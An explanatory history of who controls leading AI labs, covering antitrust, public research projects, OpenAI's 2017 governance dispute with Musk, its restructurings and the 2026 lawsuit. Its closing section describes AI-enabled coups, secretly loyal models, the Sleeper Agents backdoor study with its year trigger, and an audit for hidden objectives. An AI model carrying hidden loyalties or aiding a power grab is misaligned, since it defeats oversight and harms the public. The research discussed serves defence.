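Competition authorities can block mergers, punish firms that abuse their dominance, and sometimes break them up. They made little use of these powers as AI research became concentrated in a few companies. Merger rules were based mainly on sales, and DeepMind sold almost nothing when Google bought it. Furman, the economist on the Partnership's board, led a 2019 review for the British government that found the five largest technology firms had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years and that no authority had blocked any of them.

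Since January 2025, Britain's competition regulator has been able to examine a purchase by a company with at least a third of some British market and £350 million of British sales, even if the target sells very little. Google's purchase of DeepMind would probably have qualified.

Blocking a purchase can make a race worse, though. In the simple model of developers who finish at random within 12 years, keeping a third laboratory independent of the other two cuts the average lead from four years to three. Competition law could also hinder restraint, since rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Neither point is decisive, because common ownership didn't stop Google Brain and DeepMind from competing for hardware, and a government can authorise or order an agreement on safety. There is still a trade-off, because competition law is meant to preserve many rivals and Bostrom feared having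 too many.

Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020 and won in 2024. The department first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025. In September the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for distributing its Gemini assistant, but did not break up the company. The ruling may help rivals reach customers, but Google keeps its laboratory, chips and data centres.

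### A CERN for AI

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had briefly run Uber's AI laboratory, proposed an international project to compete with corporate AI laboratories in The New York Times in July 2017. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had too little reason to work on them. His model was CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, where thousands of scientists from many countries share expensive machines and publish their findings. He suggested that the project teach machines to read and understand text, with medicine as an early use, and wanted the result to be a public good.

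CERN's rules would suit a publicly controlled AI laboratory well. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires results to be made generally available. If an AI laboratory followed similar rules, governments would build the AI, decide on its use and share out the gains, which would answer all three questions about control.

But an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have had to outbid Google for staff, whereas no company was trying to build a rival to CERN's collider. The collider took 14 years from its approval in 1994 to its start in 2008, and an AI laboratory's computers would have become obsolete several times in that period. The United States is only an observer at CERN, and an AI laboratory without the Americans or the Chinese would have lacked many of the best people. Publishing everything would also have raised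 Alexander's objection about careless developers.

Marcus could reply that a public laboratory would be worthwhile even if it didn't win a race, because it could work on what companies neglect and let outsiders check the companies' claims. His own example was teaching machines to read, which companies have since done using the deep learning methods he thought had stalled. That weakens his forecast but not his argument about ownership, since the best of those machines are now privately owned.

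Some people inside the laboratories also expected governments to take over eventually. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-stage path for OpenAI: a non-profit, then a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". The for-profit stage began a year late, and the government project has not happened.

### Public research in 2025 and 2026

European leaders have borrowed Marcus's comparison. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. Like CERN, it involves sharing expensive machines, but private investors are to provide much of the money, and companies as well as scientists are to use the chips. That autumn the Commission also started a €107 million pilot programme for scientific AI.

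Britain opened Isambard-AI, its most powerful public supercomputer, in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced chips. Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 in a single data centre in Memphis, or 37 times as many. The chips differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to their relative computing power.

Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives academics computing time, some of it donated by Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, though it wanted to spare AI research, and in January 2026 Congress refused most of the cut. A separate federal programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to apply AI to science at the national laboratories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that agreed to take part, so both programmes rely partly on companies whose power they might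 have offset.

Switzerland has come closest to what Marcus wanted. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which none of the 16 open releases in Mozilla's survey had fully done. Apertus is much weaker than the leading companies' models, but anyone can study how its makers built it.

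## OpenAI's struggle over its own control

Public laboratories lacked the money to match Google, and less than two years after its launch, so did OpenAI, a private charity. Its founders decided they needed investors, who expect shares, which normally carry votes. The founders therefore had to settle who would control a laboratory they had created to keep AGI out of one company's hands. They argued about it privately in 2017, and the dispute later reached OpenAI's board and a federal court.

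### The need for money

In 2017, while training its Dota 2 program, OpenAI found that it needed far more computing power than it had expected. Sutskever told Musk in July that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion in the end, with spending rising exponentially every year until then. OpenAI's donations came to about $135 million in all, a little over 1 percent of $10 billion.

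On 13 July Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI says the next step came on 11 August, when its program beat the world's best Dota players in one-on-one matches. That night Musk wrote to the others that this was "the triggering event", and for the next six weeks they negotiated over a for-profit company.

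### Musk's terms

On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They were willing to let Musk have nearly full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Their only stated non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

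The talks continued, and by early September Musk was holding out for 50 to 60 percent of the shares. In an email on the 13th, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he outlined a board to which he could appoint four directors, with three more seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as investors and independent members joined. Under his plan, the board would grow to 12 people, or more like 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. At 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

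A quarter of the votes is worth more than it sounds if the four directors vote together. A motion on a board of 16 needs nine votes. Suppose that each of the other 12 directors is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. A motion that Musk's four support then passes if at least five of the 12 agree, which has probability

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{12}{k}\frac{1}{2^{12}} \approx 0.81$$

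If Musk's four directors opposed a motion, it would need votes from nine of the other 12, which would happen only about 7 percent of the time if those 12 voted by coin toss. Real directors don't vote at random, and Musk wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against him and his co-founders, they should probably lose. On a full-size board, Musk would have been very influential but could have been outvoted.

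The trouble was getting to 16. Under Musk's rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out. With seven seats filled, Musk's four would have been a majority. They would have been half of a board of eight, and the rest could have outvoted them only once there were nine. Musk's control would therefore have ended quickly if he let it end. (The other three founders could have blocked newcomers too, but they had no reason to want a board of seven.)

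Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which OpenAI describes as the proposed new structure for OpenAI.

### The email of 20 September

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they instead sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being a chief executive.

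Their argument applies even if Musk sincerely meant to give up control. He might have changed his mind as AGI came closer, when control would be worth more and he would have a better excuse for keeping it. They had a small piece of evidence that his plans could change. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he had asked them to check references with people who had worked closely with him, and one pointed out that his Mars project had started as philanthropy and become a business.

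Musk had told them that their power lay in their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. Whoever owned a nearly finished AGI could presumably do without the people who had built it. Their ability to leave would then be a safeguard early on but would stop working as the company neared AGI, when they would need it.

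Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they argued against building "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". If the danger came from the position itself, Musk's being a friend was no reason to create it for him.

I think this is right as far as it goes, but their argument depends heavily on there being an alternative. They said Musk's structure was a bad idea *especially* because another one could avoid the problem, but they did not say what the other one was. Somebody has to run a company. If every workable structure gives one person some way to take control, the fact that Musk's did so isn't enough to reject it, and the question becomes how hard taking control would be.

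They also had doubts about Altman, the person most likely to run OpenAI without Musk. In the same email they told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, or why his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had not, and admitted they had kept quiet because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years.

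### Musk's side

Musk answered nine minutes later. He called the email the final straw and told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that the earlier terms were no longer on offer.

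Musk did not reply to the argument about dictatorship, then or in any later email that has been made public. Most of what outsiders know about his reasons for wanting control comes from his opponents. In OpenAI's account, he said that he had been burned in the past by not having control, and that he needed a majority of the shares because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI also claims that he surprised the others during a discussion of succession by speaking of his children controlling AGI. The first reason is common among founders. The second explains why he wanted money but has nothing to do with who should direct AGI. The remark about his children, if he made it, describes the kind of control that Sutskever and Brockman feared.

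Musk had a fair claim to make OpenAI's decisions early on, because he was paying for most of it and a small company chasing Google has to decide things fast. Brockman's notes from November record Musk saying that he had never expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that the other people named on the website had not contributed. Musk also argued that boards of good, smart people are reasonable and almost never decide anything by a single vote. That is probably true of most boards, but it also means he would have lost little by giving up his initial majority, which he was unwilling to do.

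Musk was right to suspect that the others wanted a company without him. On 22 September, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the non-profit and knew they would have to guarantee it. In October, Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to poach staff, but they never signed. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his journal that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit company, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt".

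Musk's lawyers later quoted the last phrase as a confession. OpenAI published the surrounding pages to show that Brockman was explaining to himself why he must not make Musk a promise he might not keep. The longer version does read that way, but in it Brockman also predicts that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that they had told Musk and his staff their preference, and that they broke no promise.

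While all this was going on Musk withheld his money, and Reid Hoffman paid the salaries, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024.

### Free help for Google, and the offer from Tesla

Altman thought he could raise tens of millions of dollars in donations but wasn't sure about more. In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell the public a new cryptocurrency. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January. Some of OpenAI's safety staff were worried about it, and by January 31 Musk was against it because he thought it would make OpenAI lose its credibility.

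That day Karpathy sent Musk the count of conference papers that alarmed him so much, and in a second email argued against OpenAI's whole way of working. He thought that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. A large company could rebuild any published advance almost at once, he argued, but an advance without scale was "inert". A laboratory that couldn't afford to compete with Google but kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse" and helping Google for free.

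The history since then supports about half of this argument. In June 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT a year later. Ideas can therefore also pass from rich companies to poorer laboratories. But Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a rich partner, since it could not have built GPT-3 without one.

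Karpathy proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". He thought that, with OpenAI's help, Tesla would have a working self-driving system in two or three years and would sell enough vehicles to pay for AI research on Google's scale. Karpathy ran Tesla's AI work, so he had an interest in the plan. His self-driving forecast was also wrong, since Tesla still had no car that could drive itself unsupervised when its market value passed $1 trillion in 2021.

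Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and said that Karpathy was exactly right. He called Tesla the only path that could hope to "hold a candle to Google" and said that even then the chance was small. By OpenAI's account, he had been proposing a merger since the autumn, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars.

The merger with Tesla would have provided money, but it would have brought back the problem of control in a worse form. Musk was Tesla's chief executive, and no board of 16 would have diluted his control. Tesla's directors also had a duty to its shareholders, as Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September. Brockman had written in November that they preferred the non-profit to Tesla, and the staff did not want to work there.

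Musk left on 20 February 2018. He told the staff that they should try to raise billions in their own way and that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. OpenAI said publicly that he left to avoid a future conflict of interest. In December he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and he told its founders to find billions of dollars a year immediately or give up.

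### The charter

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk the draft a week before, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. Two of the charter's commitments concern the control of advanced AI.

OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The clause addresses the fear of 2015 and 2017, but OpenAI did not define "unduly" and left itself to judge. The clause also applies only to how AGI is used, and does not limit how much power one person may have inside OpenAI, which the founders had just spent two months fighting over.

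OpenAI's other, more unusual commitment was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was meant to prevent a late race in which nobody had time for safety. In the terms of the 2013 racing model, a developer that will join the winner has very low enmity, and a leader who believes this has much less reason to neglect safety.

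But the leader does have to believe it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, and it could hardly estimate the rival's chances without seeing work that the rival was keeping secret. By 2018 its founders already feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, and he ran the project most likely to come close, so it is hard to imagine which rival they had in mind. The two commitments are also in tension. If OpenAI put its people and computers behind the leader, the result would be a single project with no serious competitor, much as Hassabis had wanted. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause in more than eight years.

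### Capped profits and Microsoft

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit. He also found that the people he approached had some interest in donating but much more in investing. In March 2019 the founders announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could sell stakes to investors but limited their returns.

The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million, and whose share of the profits eventually came to $5 billion, would get $1 billion, and the non-profit would get the other $4 billion. A year earlier Altman had been thinking of a cap of 50 times. Either cap was high enough to let investors keep their full share of an ordinary success. It was meant to take effect only if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined, in which case most of the profits would go to the non-profit.

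The cap on returns did not determine who made decisions, so the founders added other rules. The non-profit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to the charter. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel everyone's equity if safety required it.

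On paper this was much stronger than anything DeepMind got from Google. Altman sent the plan to Musk, who asked only that OpenAI state clearly that he had no financial interest in the new company.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Until then OpenAI had rented at least some of its computers from Google, the company it was founded to counterbalance. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been achieved.

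OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's license to keep the most important technology out of one large company's hands, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's draft charter defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work. The published charter left out "creative", which probably seemed a small edit at the time. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it owned the machines that OpenAI used to train and run its models.

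### The removal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever and three directors who did not work for the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

Altman returned five days after the board fired him. Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

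The legal controls all worked. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, most of them held no shares, and no court stopped them. They lost because the people they needed could leave. In 2017 Musk had said that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave, and Sutskever and Brockman had said that this power would fade as AGI came nearer. On this evidence Musk was right, at least as of 2023, although the ability to leave protected Altman rather than the people trying to restrain him.

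Threatening to leave worked for OpenAI's staff, though it had never worked for DeepMind's, because they could go to Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could have rebuilt something close to OpenAI without a non-profit controlling it. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible reading of the charter, but the collapse would have moved the work into one of the largest companies in the world. The employees also had money at stake, since they were due to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

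One can blame the directors more than the structure, because they told the staff almost nothing about their reasons. If the board had explained itself, it might have kept enough people to survive. Toner has since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests that the directors had been short of information for some time. She and McCauley testified in 2026 about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports, but this was two and a half years too late to persuade the staff.

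### The 2025 restructuring

Investors now had good reason to dislike the non-profit's control. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on the condition that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The planned restructuring would move control from the non-profit's board to a new public benefit corporation.

Musk asked a federal court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the agreed purpose. But NBC Bay Area reported that she agreed that using the public's money to turn a non-profit into a for-profit would do significant and irreparable harm. Lovely pointed out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* how often she mentioned the attorneys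 general of California and Delaware, whose right to sue, unlike Musk's, was not in doubt.

Lovely also quotes Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, on why the plan was vulnerable. A charity can normally change its purpose only when the old one is defunct. The March of Dimes could move on from polio because vaccines had nearly eliminated it, but the work of making AGI safe and beneficial was unfinished. The non-profit's main asset was its control of a leading AI company, and Dorff thought no amount of money could replace that control for a charity with that purpose. In February, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, but the board turned them down.

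In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, and in October it completed the restructuring with the consent of both attorneys general.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit's board governs the company | The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | No cap |
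| Non-profit's share | Everything above the caps | About 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Microsoft's rights to AGI | None | A licence until 2032, which includes models built after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm OpenAI's claim |

OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026 and expects it to become the best-resourced non-profit in history. Whether it gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that *V* is the total OpenAI ever pays out and *K* the sum of all the caps. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the old arrangement gives the non-profit more when

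$$V-K>0.26\,V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V>\frac{K}{0.74}\approx 1.35\,K$$

The value of *K* is not public. If it were $1 trillion, total payments of $900 billion would bring the non-profit $234 billion under the new terms and nothing under the old terms. With payments of $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. So under the new terms the non-profit is better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse off if it builds the kind of AGI the cap was meant for. The right to extra shares makes up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not said how much.

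The attorneys general secured stronger controls than the first plan offered. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders, on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the non-profit can stop a release. But nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same few people would have to overrule themselves. The staff can also still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

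### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had first sued in a California court in February 2024. He dropped that case, filed a larger one in federal court on 5 August and later added Microsoft. Part of the case went to trial on 27 April 2026. Musk's two main claims were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jurors, according to AP.

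Musk wanted more than $100 billion for the non-profit, not for himself, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

Musk's best evidence was probably Brockman's journal and the founders' early promises not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. His case was weaker because he had never signed a gift agreement limiting how OpenAI could use his money. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had donated without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to afford to compete with Google DeepMind. They could also show that in 2017 Musk himself had wanted a for-profit in which he held most of the shares. That makes him a poor champion for the charity,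 but it doesn't settle whether the charity had a claim, since a donor with bad motives can still be right about what his money was for.

The jury did not get that far, because on 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third count. The first two dates are three years and two years before his federal filing.

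The main question was therefore when Musk knew, or should have known, what he was complaining about. He told the court that he understood only in 2023. OpenAI could point to March 2019, when Altman sent him the announcement of the capped-profit company and mentioned talks about a multi-billion-dollar investment. Musk could fairly answer that a capped company under a charity's control differed from what it later became. In October 2022 he had texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". He sent that text before the date he gave in court but after all three deadlines, so it helps neither side much.

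The jury was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as her own. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form told jurors to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late. As a result, no court has decided whether the donations created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft helped it do so. The two attorneys general can still sue on the public's behalf, so Musk exaggerated when he called the result a free licence to loot charities. But both had already accepted the restructuring, and it isn't clear who else could bring these questions to court.

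Musk announced the same day that he would appeal, and some headlines wrongly reported that he had already filed. Other parts of the case were still open, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. When Mondaq's article was published, some time after 10 August, she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. A different case, which xAI had brought over trade secrets, did reach the appeals court over the summer. The judge has suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

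In the remaining claims, which are closer to the origins of the dispute, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of suppressing competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she did not dismiss them. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. OpenAI has its own harassment claims against Musk, which he denies.

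### From "AGI dictatorship" to AI-enabled coups

Sutskever and Brockman never explained how control of a company would turn into a dictatorship. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tried to explain it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that a would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. Such refusals have stopped many coups, but a dictator with AI that can do these people's jobs would no longer need their help.

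They describe how this could happen from inside a laboratory. Its head might openly direct a huge workforce of AI systems that obey only him. Or a few insiders might train the systems to have a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden as the government and the army came to depend on them. Sole access to the strongest systems for hacking, designing weapons or planning would also help, even if it lasted only a few months.

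This makes the argument of September 2017 much stronger. In 2023, more than 700 employees could overturn a decision by threatening to leave, because OpenAI could not run without them. If AI systems did most of the research, the company could let those employees go. Their power would fade, as Sutskever and Brockman had predicted, and neither the staff nor the board could restrain a chief executive.

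The secret loyalty is the least speculative part, because researchers have built small versions of it. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The model was far from one that plots for one man, and the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, but a disloyal insider would do the same.

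There are reasons to doubt the larger story. A company has no army, and a suspicious government could cut the power to a data centre. The head of one laboratory would also face rivals with systems about as good as his. Altman had hoped for this check in 2015, and it is a real one as long as the laboratories stay close in capability. It would do little against a head of state who had the most capable AI, and Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as much as about chief executives.

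Among other remedies, they propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, no matter who orders it, access to the strongest systems for more than one body, and outside audits for hidden loyalties. Anthropic included a rule similar to the first in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request.

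A company that can train a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing, so the effectiveness of such a rule depends on the quality of the audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as the public can, failed.
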